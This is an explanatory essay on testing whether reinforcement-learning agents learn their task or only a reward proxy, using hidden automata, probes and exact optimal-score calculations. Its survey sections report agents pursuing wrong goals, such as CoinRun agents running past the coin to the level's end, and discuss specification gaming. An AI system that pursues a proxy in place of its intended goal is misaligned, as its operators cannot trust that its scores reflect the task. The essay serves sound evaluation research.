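# Testing whether a trained agent learned its task or only its reward: audits with hidden automata

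## Why earning reward does not show that a task was learned

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called a reward, and a training algorithm then adjusts the program so that behaviour which brought more reward becomes more likely. A high score after training is weaker evidence that the program has learned its task than developers commonly assume, because programs with quite different internal workings can earn the same reward. One way to study this problem is to build tasks so small and exactly specified that an experimenter can measure how well a program scores separately from whether it keeps track of what the task requires it to track.

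Suppose a program helps write a string of 0s and 1s, choosing the symbol at some steps while the rest are drawn at random. It earns a reward of 1 if the finished string contains an even number of 1s, and nothing otherwise. A program that keeps count can do well, because it can make the total even whenever it chooses the last symbol. But if the program chose every symbol, it could earn the full reward each time by writing only 0s, without counting anything, and an observer who saw only the score could not tell it from a perfect counter. When even one symbol is random, always choosing 0 earns the reward only half the time.

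### Agents, automata and memory

The program is called an agent, its rule for choosing actions is a policy, one complete string is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return. The reward here is sparse, meaning that the agent receives a single number at the end, with no indication of which earlier choices helped. Average return is then the share of episodes that succeed.

*Uncovering the 'state'* (Langdon, Song and Niv, 2019), a review of how neuroscience and machine learning use the term, describes a state as a summary of the past that keeps whatever matters for what comes next. In its example, an animal sees a green or a red light and then, after a delay, a lever. Pressing the lever is rewarded after green, and leaving it alone is rewarded after red. The light is gone by the time the lever appears, so the animal has to treat the same lever as two different situations.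 The review also distinguishes the environment state, the actual condition of the task, from the agent state, whatever the agent holds internally. A poor match between them limits how well the agent can do. In the counting task, the environment state is a single bit, even or odd, and the question is whether the agent also holds that bit.

A deterministic finite automaton specifies such a task completely. It has a finite set of states, a set of symbols, a transition table that gives the next state for each state and symbol, a start state, and a set of accepting states. For the counting task, known as parity, the states are "even" and "odd", and "even" is both the start state and the accepting state. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. The string 1, 0, 1, 1 takes the automaton through odd, odd, even and odd, so the string earns no reward.

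*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) uses automata of this kind to test trained agents. The experimenter has the automaton's table and knows its current state at every step, but the agent is given neither. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and no independent replication has appeared, so conclusions that rely on its numbers call for caution.

The state is hidden only in that the agent does not see it directly. The agent sees every symbol as it appears, including the random ones, as well as whether it controls the current step and how much time remains. Because the start state and the table are fixed, anyone who knew the rule could work out the exact state from the symbols so far. In many other reinforcement learning problems, the observer lacks the information to do this. Whether a cloudy sky will turn to snow, another example from Langdon and colleagues,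 depends on temperature, pressure and humidity, which an observer may be unable to sense, so the observer can only assign a probability. In parity, the random symbols still to come are uncertain, but the current state is not. An agent that lacks the state has either failed to discover from its rewards which running calculation matters, or failed to carry out that calculation and remember the result.

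An agent's memory depends on its type of neural network. A plain feedforward network computes its output from the current input alone, so it can keep a count only if it is given the whole string. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from one step to the next and updates it with each symbol. This suits parity, which requires only one flip for each 1. A transformer, the design behind current language models, instead processes all the earlier symbols at every step and must recompute the count in a fixed number of layers. Allchin trained recurrent networks and transformers to name the state, with the right answers supplied. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common recurrent design, stayed perfectly accurate on strings four times as long as those in training, while a plain transformer fell to 0.55 on parity, about chance.

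A network's internal activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. A probe is a simple classifier that an experimenter trains afterwards to predict something from those activations, in this case whether the count is even or odd. The probe has to be simple because a powerful classifier might compute the count itself from traces of the individual symbols. If a simple probe predicts the state accurately on new episodes, the network contains that information in an accessible form, but the agent may not use it.

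### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration that an agent can earn reward without learning its task uses CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained feedforward agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end beside a wall. Then they moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agents ran and jumped as competently as before, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. During training, going right had earned the same reward as going for the coin. Agents trained with the coin randomly placed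 in just 2% of levels went for it far more reliably.

This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it for learning systems of any kind. In a new setting, the system can still do what the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. The paper distinguishes this from specification gaming, where the designers have written down the wrong reward. In CoinRun the reward was right throughout, but the training levels left open which goal it stood for. The definition is loose about both what a system can do and which goal its behaviour fits, as the paper partly acknowledges. A system "can" do a task if a little extra tuning would get it to do so, a criterion the paper calls provisional. Its behaviour "fits" a goal if one can view the behaviour as solving that task, so several goals may fit at once.

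Langosco and colleagues hypothesised that the agent had learned to go right, but its behaviour also fitted "go to the tall wall at the end". To distinguish the two, they built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right, through the wall and beyond, which favours the first description. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just in front of the wall. The critic and the part of the agent that chooses actions had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

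In another of their experiments, agents that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They usually went for the gem, apparently preferring colour to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) returned to this set-up and found that preferences that had seemed to concern shape came from the colour channel through which the network happened to detect its target. Agents' choices between a green line and a red line, which have the same shape, correlated clearly with their choices between the gem and the red line.

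Langosco and colleagues offered a formal criterion for goal misgeneralisation. It compares how well an agent's path is predicted by policies that pursue some goal and by "devices" that follow fixed rules without pursuing one. Under this criterion, goal misgeneralisation occurs when the goal-seeking policies predict the path better and the reward in the new setting is low. The method worked in a small grid world, where it assigned a probability of 0.9999 to goal-seeking for a policy that walked to the target's old location, and 0.07 for one that had lost its way. But it requires a prior over possible goals, which is hard to choose, and the calculation becomes intractable as environments grow.

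It also doesn't specify how low "low" is, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. This matters because two reasonable baselines for the same game can give different readings of the same score. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their conventionally trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, which might suggest that it was pursuing coins, though imperfectly. But a crude policy that only moves right, with random jumps, collected the coin in 55.50%. The paper promotes a proprietary remedy, which gave the team a reason to make the standard agent look bad, but the comparison is simple and the lesson doesn't depend on their product. Langosco and colleagues had used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would bump into an invisible coin.

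Later work has made the behavioural approach more systematic. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put agents from more than 100 training sequences into mazes with 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object each agent reached first. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs, so the preferences were fairly coherent. Goals learned early often outlasted later training. However, these preferences are only frequencies of choices, so they don't show what an agent keeps track of.

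Two follow-up studies suggest that agents that behave alike can differ a good deal internally: one seems to lack information about the object it was trained to reach, while the other has that information but does not always act on it. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues took a CoinRun agent that ran past displaced coins and trained helper policies to decide when an expert should take over. A helper that used the raw image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A helper that used the agent's internal features called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. They infer that the agent's features do not capture the coin at all. This evidence is indirect, since coins often lay on ledges and a helper could do well by attending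 to ledges alone. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese that was always near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes ignores it and heads for that corner, but it still tracks the cheese's location internally, and does so redundantly.

### What a known automaton settles

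Allchin presents the hidden automaton as a remedy for this informality. In a video game nobody has a complete list of the distinctions that matter, so the experimenter has to propose a "true goal" and argue for it from the agent's movements. An automaton supplies that list, and its table lets the experimenter compute the best success rate any agent could achieve, which is a fixed reference point for every score. The experimenter can also compare the true state with what a probe reads at each step. This comparison works under the same conditions as training, so the experimenter can find out whether something is missing without moving the coin.

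An automaton's table specifies the state and which endings earn reward, but it does not show which aim guides a policy when several aims would have produced the same choices in training. The table therefore helps with an audit but does not solve goal misgeneralisation. The worry that an agent "learned only its reward" also combines three different findings, which need different evidence.

In the most dramatic case, an agent does nearly as well as possible, but the probe finds little trace of the latent state. This is rare in the one large sample available. Allchin trained agents on 153 randomly generated automata. On 106 of them, the probe recovered less than half of what a perfect reading would give, although the networks could represent the state. The median agent in that group reached 48% of the best possible success rate, and only two of the 106 reached 85%.

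An agent that has learned almost nothing, but whose score suggests partial mastery, is much easier to overlook. In the parity task, for example, suppose the agent controls each step with probability one half, and the symbol is otherwise random. If it controls the last step and knows the count, it always wins, and if the last symbol is random, it wins half the time. The best possible success rate is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. An agent that picks all its symbols at random wins half the time, which is 0.67 of that optimum. Allchin trained GRU agents on this task with A2C, a comparatively weak algorithm. They averaged 0.66 of the optimum, about the same as random play, and the probe performed at chance.

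An agent can also track the right state but use it to pursue the wrong goal. It might count the 1s correctly and use that count to pursue some other outcome that happened to coincide with an even total during training. The maze network comes close to this pattern. A probe that tested only for the state would not detect the wrong goal.

None of these findings implies that the agent represents reward, let alone desires it. In the parity task, the reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the network, and the agent does not observe it. Shah and colleagues state that their definition requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a "desire" to pursue one. One of their examples supports this caution. They studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When they substituted a partner that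 visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than random play, even though it could observe the penalties it was collecting.

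## How a hidden-automaton audit is built

Allchin builds each task in a fixed order. The experimenter writes the task as an automaton, hides its state from the agent, lets the agent choose only some of the symbols, and gives a reward only if the string leaves the automaton in an accepting state. The experimenter then computes the best achievable score, discards tasks that random play solves, and confirms that the network can represent the automaton's state. The agent trains only after these checks, and the experimenter measures its return and its internal state on the same episodes.

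### Writing the rule down and hiding the state

One example is the rule "the string, read as a binary number, is divisible by 3". Appending a digit to a binary number doubles the number and adds the digit, so the automaton only has to track the remainder after division by 3. It needs three states, one for each remainder. It starts at remainder 0, which is also the accepting state, and moves as follows.

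| Current remainder | Next remainder after a 0 | Next remainder after a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

The string 1, 1, 0 is 6 in binary. It takes the automaton through remainders 1, 0 and 0, so it earns the reward.

Automata can describe less artificial tasks too. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a close relative, the reward machine, an automaton that determines when an agent earns reward. An engineer can write one by hand, translate it from a formal specification or learn it from data. Allchin's catalogue of 15 tasks, with between 2 and 20 states, includes counters like the one above, detectors for short patterns, and small models of workflows. Whatever the table's origin, the audit judges the agent against it. If the table omits a distinction that matters in the real task, the audit can't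 detect an agent that misses that distinction. If it contains two states that no later symbols could distinguish, the probe will penalise an agent for ignoring a difference that has no consequences.

Researchers who use reward machines normally give the agent the machine's state, because this makes learning much easier. In an example from Li and colleagues, a robot has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot. If the robot knows whether the machine is in its "no gold yet" or "gold collected" state, it can dig in the first and head for the depot in the second, without having to remember whether it has collected gold. An audit withholds the state to test whether the agent builds that memory itself.

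Withholding the state doesn't lower the best achievable score here, because the symbols determine the state. Li and colleagues prove a related result for reward machines. Hiding the true labels of events leaves optimal behaviour unchanged if the agent observes its environment fully, but can change it if the agent observes only part. Under partial observation, a low score might reflect missing information instead of poor learning, and the experimenter would have to separate the two causes.

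### Giving the agent only part of the control

Giving the agent full control would make most of these tasks trivial, because it could memorise one accepted string. For example, the string of 0s that solves the parity task also solves divisibility by 3.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe the same weakness in the Atari games used to test learning agents. In the original emulator, nearly every game starts identically and responds identically to the same actions. A program called the Brute exploits this by following the best sequence of actions it has found and occasionally trying a random deviation. After 50 million frames it averaged 6,909 points in *Asterix*, against 3,501 for the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard learning agent. The team then gave the emulator a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of taking the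 agent's new one. The Brute's average fell to 308, but DQN's fell only to 3,123.

Partial control also prevents an agent from succeeding by memorising sequences. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability *p*; otherwise the environment draws one uniformly at random. Allchin's standard setting is *p* = 0.5, with training strings of 4 to 32 symbols and further tests on strings of 65 to 128. An agent could memorise a response to each of the 16 binary strings of length 4, but there are more than four billion of length 32.

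Machado and colleagues considered a similar scheme, where a random action occasionally replaces the agent's own. They preferred repeated actions, partly because one random move can ruin a careful policy, for example when a character stands on a narrow ledge. This objection is much weaker for an automaton, because the experimenter can calculate exactly how much the random symbols lower a perfect player's reward.

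Randomising the starting point instead would work less well. Machado and colleagues note that the rest of an Atari game would still be deterministic, so programs like the Brute still do well. In an automaton, a random start hidden from the agent would also create real uncertainty. If the agent did not know whether parity had begun at "even" or "odd", it could never win more than half the time, however well it counted.

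Rewarding the agent only at the end of the string also keeps the state hidden from the training algorithm. If the experimenter rewarded the agent whenever the automaton was in an accepting state, the rewards in the parity task would reveal the state at every step. The random symbols don't reveal the state, because the environment draws them without regard to it. The agent can therefore learn which features of the string matter only from the final reward.

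### Computing the best achievable score

Since the experimenter knows the table and the probability of control, a short calculation gives the best achievable success rate. Allchin calls this the exact oracle. It works backwards from the end of the string:

V(q, 0) = 1 if q is an accepting state, and 0 otherwise

V(q, r) = p · max over a of V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − p) · average over a of V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

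Here q is the current state, r is the number of steps left, and V(q, r) is the probability of finishing in an accepting state under the best possible play from that point. The symbol a leads from q to the state δ(q, a), which the experimenter looks up in the transition table. As before, p is the probability that the agent controls a step.

The top line gives the value when no steps are left and the outcome is settled. The other line calculates the value from the possible next states. If the agent controls the step, it picks the symbol that leads to the most valuable next state, hence the "max" term. If the environment controls it, each symbol is equally likely, so the value is the average over the next states. The experimenter calculates the values for one step left, uses them to calculate those for two steps left, and continues up to the full length T. The value at the start state, V(q₀,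 T), is the best achievable success rate for the task.

Backward induction takes little compute because it goes through states instead of strings. For divisibility by 3 with strings of length 32, it needs 3 × 2 × 32 = 192 look-ups.

The same recursion gives two other reference points. Setting p to 0 gives the success rate of an agent that picks all its symbols at random, and setting p to 1 gives the success rate under full control. Allchin combines the three figures into control leverage, the share of the gap between random play and full control that the best partial-control agent closes.

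### Three automata worked by hand

All three examples use p = 0.5. For parity, the value with one step left is the 0.75 worked out earlier. It is the same from both states because one of the two symbols leads to "even" from either. With two steps left, every symbol leads to a state with value 0.75, so the value is again 0.75. The same holds at every greater length, while random play wins half the time.

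This calculation also shows that in parity, only the last choice affects the success of an agent that knows the state, because the agent can correct the count at the end whichever symbols it chose earlier. It gets to make that last choice in only half of all episodes.

The rule "the last digit is 0", which is the same as divisibility by 2, also has a two-state automaton, with one state for each possible last digit. With one step left, the agent writes a 0 if it controls the step, and otherwise the environment writes a 0 half the time, so the best achievable win rate is 0.75. Random play wins half the time. Parity has the same figures, so the random-play baseline is 0.5 divided by 0.75, or 0.67, for both tasks. But an agent can play this task perfectly by always writing 0, without remembering anything.

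For divisibility by 3, an agent with one step left can reach remainder 0 from remainders 0 and 1, so each is worth 0.75. Neither symbol leads from remainder 2 to remainder 0, so remainder 2 is worth 0.

With two steps left, remainder 0 leads to remainder 0 or 1, both worth 0.75 with one step to go, so its value is 0.75 whoever controls the step. Remainder 1 leads to remainder 2, worth 0, or remainder 0, worth 0.75. An agent in control chooses remainder 0, while the environment's move yields 0.375 on average, so the value is ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.375 = 0.5625. Remainder 2 has the same value because it leads to remainder 1, worth 0.75, or back to itself, worth 0. Repeating the calculation once more gives the last row.

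| Steps left | Value at remainder 0 | Value at remainder 1 | Value at remainder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| 3 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.5625 |

As the string gets longer, all three values approach 9/13, or about 0.692. Random play does best on short strings because three of the eight strings of length 3 (0, 3 and 6 in binary) are divisible by 3. On long strings it wins about a third of the time. The random-play baseline is therefore 0.53 at length 3 and falls to 0.48 as strings get longer.

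In this task, unlike in parity, some choices before the last step matter. At remainder 2 with two steps left, writing a 0 leads to a position worth 0.75, while writing a 1 leads to a position worth 0.

The table below compares the three tasks for long strings. The last column gives the success rate of an agent that writes 0 whenever it has control.

| Task | Best achievable | Random play | Random-play baseline | Always writing 0 |
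|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Last digit is 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.33 |

Control leverage is 0.50 for parity and for the last-digit task, and 0.54 for divisibility by 3, so it can't distinguish parity, which requires counting, from the last-digit task, which requires no memory. The oracle gives the value of perfect play, but finding which kinds of imperfect play come close to that value requires other calculations.

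The best achievable rate also hardly changes with string length, at least after the first few steps. A perfect player would do about as well on strings of 100 symbols as on strings of 30, so if an agent does well on the shorter strings and badly on the longer ones, the problem is what it learned.

### Dividing by the optimum, or subtracting random play first

Normalised return is the agent's success rate divided by the best achievable rate. A score of 1.0 is optimal, but random play scores well above 0, which makes weak agents look better than they are.

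The usual alternative subtracts the random score first. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula:

(score − random score) / (optimal score − random score)

Random play then scores 0 and optimal play scores 1. The formula is common in reinforcement learning, although its reference values are often less reliable than an automaton's. The "optimal" scores in that paper come from earlier publications. Keshari (2026) points out in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that the widely used scale for Atari games sets random play at 0 and human play at 1, so a score of 1 there does not show what the best achievable score is.

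The choice of scale matters most when random play does well. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* lists some simulated robotics tasks in which a random policy scores 0 out of 1,000, so the two scales agree exactly. Once the experimenter subtracts random play, a normalised return of 0.66 falls to about 0 on parity but only to 0.34 on divisibility by 3, which indicates modest learning.

Subtracting the random-play baseline b from a normalised return n and dividing by 1 − b gives a score that is 0 for random play and 1 for optimal play. The baseline depends on both the automaton and how much control the agent has. In parity, the optimum is (1 + p)/2, where p is the probability that the agent controls a step. An agent that controls a fifth of the steps can win at most 60% of the time, and random play wins half the time, so random play has a normalised return of 0.83. At p = 0.5, the same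 return is about halfway from random play to perfect play. Within a task, normalised returns are comparable across control probabilities only in the sense that 1.0 always means optimal, though Allchin describes them as comparable.

Subtracting the random-play baseline magnifies sampling noise. If an agent's true success rate on parity is 0.75, its measured rate over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of about 0.014. That error becomes 0.018 in normalised return but 0.055 on the scale that subtracts random play. The simplest remedy is to report the normalised return with the baseline beside it, so that readers can convert between the two scales.

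Keshari's experiments show that comparison with random play can reverse a conclusion, although they come from a preprint by one independent researcher and use fairly short training runs. In *Miner*, a game from Procgen, the suite of generated games that includes CoinRun, agents that drew their actions from their learned probabilities averaged 5.93 on new levels, about five times the 1.17 of random play. When the same trained networks always took their most probable action, they averaged 0.60, worse than random play. An audit therefore needs to specify how the agent selects its actions and use the same method when measuring the return and collecting activations. Otherwise the two measurements may describe different policies.

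### Discarding easy tasks and checking capacity

Some automata are useless for an audit because any agent would succeed on them. One of Allchin's candidates accepted every string that contained the pattern 0010. A random sequence of 0s and 1s takes 18 symbols on average to produce that pattern, so a long enough random string will probably contain it. Allchin discarded the task after finding that random play reached the optimum. Among randomly generated automata, Allchin kept only those for which optimal play beat random play by more than 0.08 and the optimum was below 0.98.

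This filter removes tasks that require no skill, but it still lets through tasks that require no memory, such as "last digit is 0", which has the same figures as parity. Allchin keeps this automaton in the catalogue as an easy comparison, because an agent that fails parity but succeeds here has a problem with counting, not with the general set-up. To select only tasks that require memory, an auditor would also have to test simple fixed policies, as in the last column of the comparison above.

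The experimenter then runs a capacity check to test whether the network can represent the automaton's state. They generate random strings, label every step with the true state, and train a fresh network of the same architecture to predict those labels. If this network succeeds, a later failure to find the state in the trained agent means the agent didn't learn it. If it fails, the architecture may be at fault, and the experimenter can't attribute the agent's failure to the reward.

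The form of the input matters as much as the type of network. The GRU that passed on counting tasks processed the whole string, while a feedforward network that saw only the last few symbols performed at chance on long strings. The amount of labelled data matters too. On one of Allchin's automata, with 20 states and 10 symbols, the network needed 104,000 labelled samples, ten times the usual number, to reach perfect accuracy. With the usual number, it might have seemed unable to represent the state. A pass is therefore more informative than a failure, though even a pass shows only that the network can learn the state from labels, not whether it can learn it from a single reward at the end.

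### Reading the state on the same episodes

The agents are trained in the standard way. For each randomly generated automaton, Allchin trained a GRU agent from five random initialisations, because the same algorithm can succeed from one and fail from another. The experimenter then freezes each agent, runs it on new episodes, and records the outcome of each episode and, at every step, the network's activations and the automaton's true state.

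The state probe is a linear classifier, which predicts the state from a weighted sum of the activations just before the layer that selects the action. The experimenter fits it on some episodes and measures its accuracy on others. Neighbouring steps of an episode resemble each other, so splitting an episode between fitting and testing would inflate the measured accuracy.

Raw accuracy is misleading when some states occur more often than others. An agent that always writes 0 in the last-digit task keeps the automaton in its accepting state about 75% of the time, so a classifier that ignored the activations and always guessed that state would be right 75% of the time. The probe gap subtracts this. It is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent state, which is the "majority" figure in the formula for recovery:

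recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

Recovery is the probe gap divided by the largest gap possible, so 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reading. In the last-digit task, where the majority figure is 0.75, a probe that is right 90% of the time has a gap of 0.15 and a recovery of 0.6. In parity, if "even" and "odd" are equally common, the same accuracy gives a gap of 0.40 and a recovery of 0.8. The same gap can also give different recoveries. A gap of 0.20 gives a recovery of 0.4 in parity, but only 0.3 in divisibility by 3 when all three remainders are equally common.

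This adjustment resembles subtracting the random-play score from the return, but it works less well when one state dominates. If an agent steered the automaton into one state and kept it there, the majority figure would approach 1, leaving little to predict. Probing the same frozen network on random strings avoids this problem because the agent no longer influences which states occur.

An activation edit tests whether the agent uses the information that the probe finds. The fitted probe identifies a direction in the activations along which its prediction changes from one state to another. The experimenter shifts the activations in that direction during an episode and checks whether the agent's preferred symbol changes as the automaton's table predicts. In divisibility by 3, for example, if the agent controls the last step and the remainder is 0, the right symbol is 0. If the experimenter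 shifts the activations towards remainder 1, an agent that relies on the state should write 1 instead. A shift of the same size in a random direction serves as a control, because any large enough disturbance might change the agent's choice.

The edit is informative only where the right symbol depends on the state. In the last-digit task, 0 is right in both states, so a perfect agent should not respond to the edit, even if it holds the state internally. In parity, the edit is informative only at the final step, because before then an agent that knows the state can write either symbol without loss.

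### Combining return and state

Allchin uses two cut-offs to turn the measurements into verdicts. If the average recovery across the trained copies of an agent is below 0.5, and the capacity check has shown that the network could represent the state, the automaton has a perception gap, regardless of the return. If recovery is at least 0.5 but the normalised return is below 0.85, it has a planning gap. Otherwise, Allchin counts the task as solved.

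Averages can hide disagreement between copies. Recoveries of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 average 0.42, which counts as a perception gap even though two copies acquired the state almost perfectly.

The effect of the cut-off for return also depends on the scale. On a scale that subtracts random play, a normalised return of 0.85 becomes 0.55 for parity and 0.71 for divisibility by 3. Allchin tested the effect on the 47 random automata whose state the probe recovered. With a cut-off of 0.85 on normalised return, 21 had planning gaps and 26 counted as solved. With the same cut-off on the scale that subtracts random play, 34 had planning gaps and 13 counted as solved. The number of perception gaps did not change, since that verdict does not depend on return.

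Allchin's rule for perception gaps ignores return, so it puts agents that score well but have no readable state in the same group as agents that have learned almost nothing. The table below separates them.

| | Probe reads the state | Probe does not read the state |
|---|---|---|
| **High return** | Solved, as far as these measurements go. An activation edit can test whether the agent uses the state. | Perception gap behind a good score, provided the capacity check succeeded. The experimenter should first rule out a task that needs no memory, such as "last digit is 0". |
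| **Low return** | Planning gap. The network contains the state, but the agent does not turn it into good choices. | Perception gap, provided the capacity check succeeded; otherwise no verdict. If the return is near the random-play baseline, the agent may have learned nothing useful. |

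## Which parts of the state a successful agent must represent

An agent's failure to track part of the automaton's state is a defect only if that part would ever change what the agent should do. A low probe score may mean that the agent lacks something it needs, or that the table includes distinctions that don't affect good play. Automata theory identifies the distinctions needed to recognise an accepted string. The oracle shows which of these, often only some, also matter for choosing symbols.

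### Histories that no continuation can separate

An automaton that counts 1s modulo 4 has states 0, 1, 2 and 3. Reading a 1 moves it to the next state, or from 3 back to 0, and reading a 0 leaves it where it is. Its accepting states are 0 and 2, so it accepts exactly the strings with an even number of 1s. This is the parity task, which needs only two states. An engineer could merge state 0 with state 2, and state 1 with state 3, without changing which strings earn the reward.

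The general rule behind such mergers is Nerode equivalence. Two strings are equivalent if, whatever symbols follow, the automaton accepts both of the completed strings or neither. In the parity task, the strings 0 and 11 are equivalent even though the four-state automaton puts them in different states, because both are accepted after any continuation with an even number of 1s and rejected after any other. A finite automaton can recognise a rule exactly when the rule sorts all strings into finitely many equivalence classes, a result from the 1950s known as the Myhill–Nerode theorem. The minimal automaton, which is the smallest one that recognises the rule, has one state per class.

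To find how many states a task needs, an experimenter removes any states that the automaton can't reach from its start state, then separates the accepting states from the rest. They split a group whenever one symbol sends two of its members to different groups, and repeat this until no group splits. In the four-state counter, the groups {0, 2} and {1, 3} never split, so the task needs only two states. For divisibility of binary numbers by 3, the starting groups are remainder 0 and remainders {1, 2}. Reading a 1 takes remainder 1 to remainder 0 but leaves remainder 2 unchanged, so the second group splits and the task needs all three states.

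Redundant states can make a sound agent look deficient. Suppose an agent represents only "even" or "odd", and the experimenter probes it against the four-state table. If all four states are equally common, the probe can identify the right pair but can do no better than chance within it, so its accuracy is 0.50, compared with 0.25 for always guessing the same state. Recovery is (0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or one third, which counts as a perception gap under Allchin's cut-off of 0.5. Against the two-state table, the same agent has a recovery of 1.

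Reinforcement learning researchers use a related idea, bisimulation, for environments that involve chance. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines two states as bisimilar when every action yields the same immediate reward from both and the same probabilities of moving to each group of bisimilar states. Merging bisimilar states loses no information relevant to reward, but an agent can often merge more. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes a hierarchy of groupings, with bisimulation as the finest and grouping by optimal action alone as the coarsest. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) shows that an agent can merge histories if each action has the same optimal value in all of them, even when bisimulation would separate them.

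### Choosing a symbol takes less than recognising a string

In the last-digit task, a recogniser needs both of its states, but a player that always writes 0 needs neither. If a probe finds no trace of the state in such a player, the player is not faulty.

Divisibility by 3 is less clear-cut. The values worked out earlier give the best symbol for each remainder.

| Steps left | At remainder 0 | At remainder 1 | At remainder 2 |
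|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | either |
| 2 | either | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | either |

The pattern keeps alternating on longer strings. No single choice requires the agent to tell all three remainders apart, because at each step either symbol is safe for one of them. But an agent that remembered only the distinctions its current choice required would soon fail, because later choices can require others. Suppose it has two steps left and does not distinguish remainder 0 from remainder 1. It can safely write a 1 in both cases. This takes remainder 0 to remainder 1 and remainder 1 to remainder 0, and the last step then requires a different symbol in each case.

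Parity is an extreme case because only the last choice depends on the count. A recurrent network can't reread the string, so it still has to update the count at every symbol. A transformer could ignore the count until the end and then compute it from the whole string, so failing to find the count with a probe at earlier steps would not show a defect.

How far back an agent must remember also depends on how it plays. Allchin points out that an agent can cancel a random symbol in parity by repeating it later. An agent could use every step it controls to make the total even again. It would then need to count only the 1s since its last choice, which is two steps back on average at the standard setting, and it would still play optimally. This short count always matches the automaton's true state on the agent's own episodes, so a probe could read the state from it, but the two would soon diverge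 on strings the agent had not steered.

### Scoring the probe against a coarser state

Allchin's 153 random automata were not minimised after they were generated, so redundant states could have produced some of the perception gaps. Of the 153, 33 were not minimal. Twenty-six had states unreachable from the start and ten had reachable states that were Nerode-equivalent, including three with both. Unreachable states cannot produce these gaps because they never occur in an episode. Equivalent states could cause the problem described above for the four-state counter.

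Allchin used the oracle to check for this. The check merges two states if they have the same optimal value and the same set of optimal symbols at every possible number of remaining steps. It then rescores the probe on whether it identifies the merged group. This grouping includes every Nerode merger and sometimes merges more states, because two states can be interchangeable for a player even if some continuation separates them. The grouping was coarser than the original states on 28 automata. When Allchin rescored all the trained agents, no automaton's verdict changed, and the same 106 had perception gaps.

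The check could change the verdicts on only 28 of the 153 automata. On the other 125, the merged groups were the original states, so the new score had to equal the old one. Ten of the 28 had Nerode-equivalent states, which leaves at most 18 where control required fewer state distinctions than recognition.

Allchin calls the grouping conservative because it merges only states that agree at every horizon, and an agent may not need some of the distinctions that remain. For example, if the task is to write a binary number divisible by 4, always writing 0 is optimal and requires no memory, because any number ending in 00 is divisible by 4. Yet with one step left, a string that ends in 0 has a 0.75 chance of success under the best play, while a string that ends in 1 has none. The grouping separates these strings because their values differ, so an agent that always wrote 0 would score lower on a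 probe despite playing optimally. Allchin therefore presents the result as a robustness check and doesn't claim to have found the smallest representation that an agent needs.

The check makes it unlikely that redundant states explain the perception gaps, but some agents may still have lacked only distinctions they didn't need. This is most plausible for the two of the 106 automata on which agents reached 85% of the optimum, since an agent that plays so well can't lack much that matters. It is a poor explanation for the gaps on most of the others, where agents played badly.

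### What general theorems prove

A more ambitious approach is to prove that any successful agent must contain certain information, however it was built. The best-known attempt is Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970, which they summarised as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem proves much less. Under strong assumptions, it shows that an agent that minimises the disorder of its environment must respond to each state in a fixed way. But that response could be the same in every state, as with an agent that always writes 0, and few people would say such an agent contains a model of its environment.

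Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result by requiring the agent to succeed at many goals. Their environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. The agent sees the current state and receives a goal, which is a sequence of up to n subgoals. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They then show how to recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

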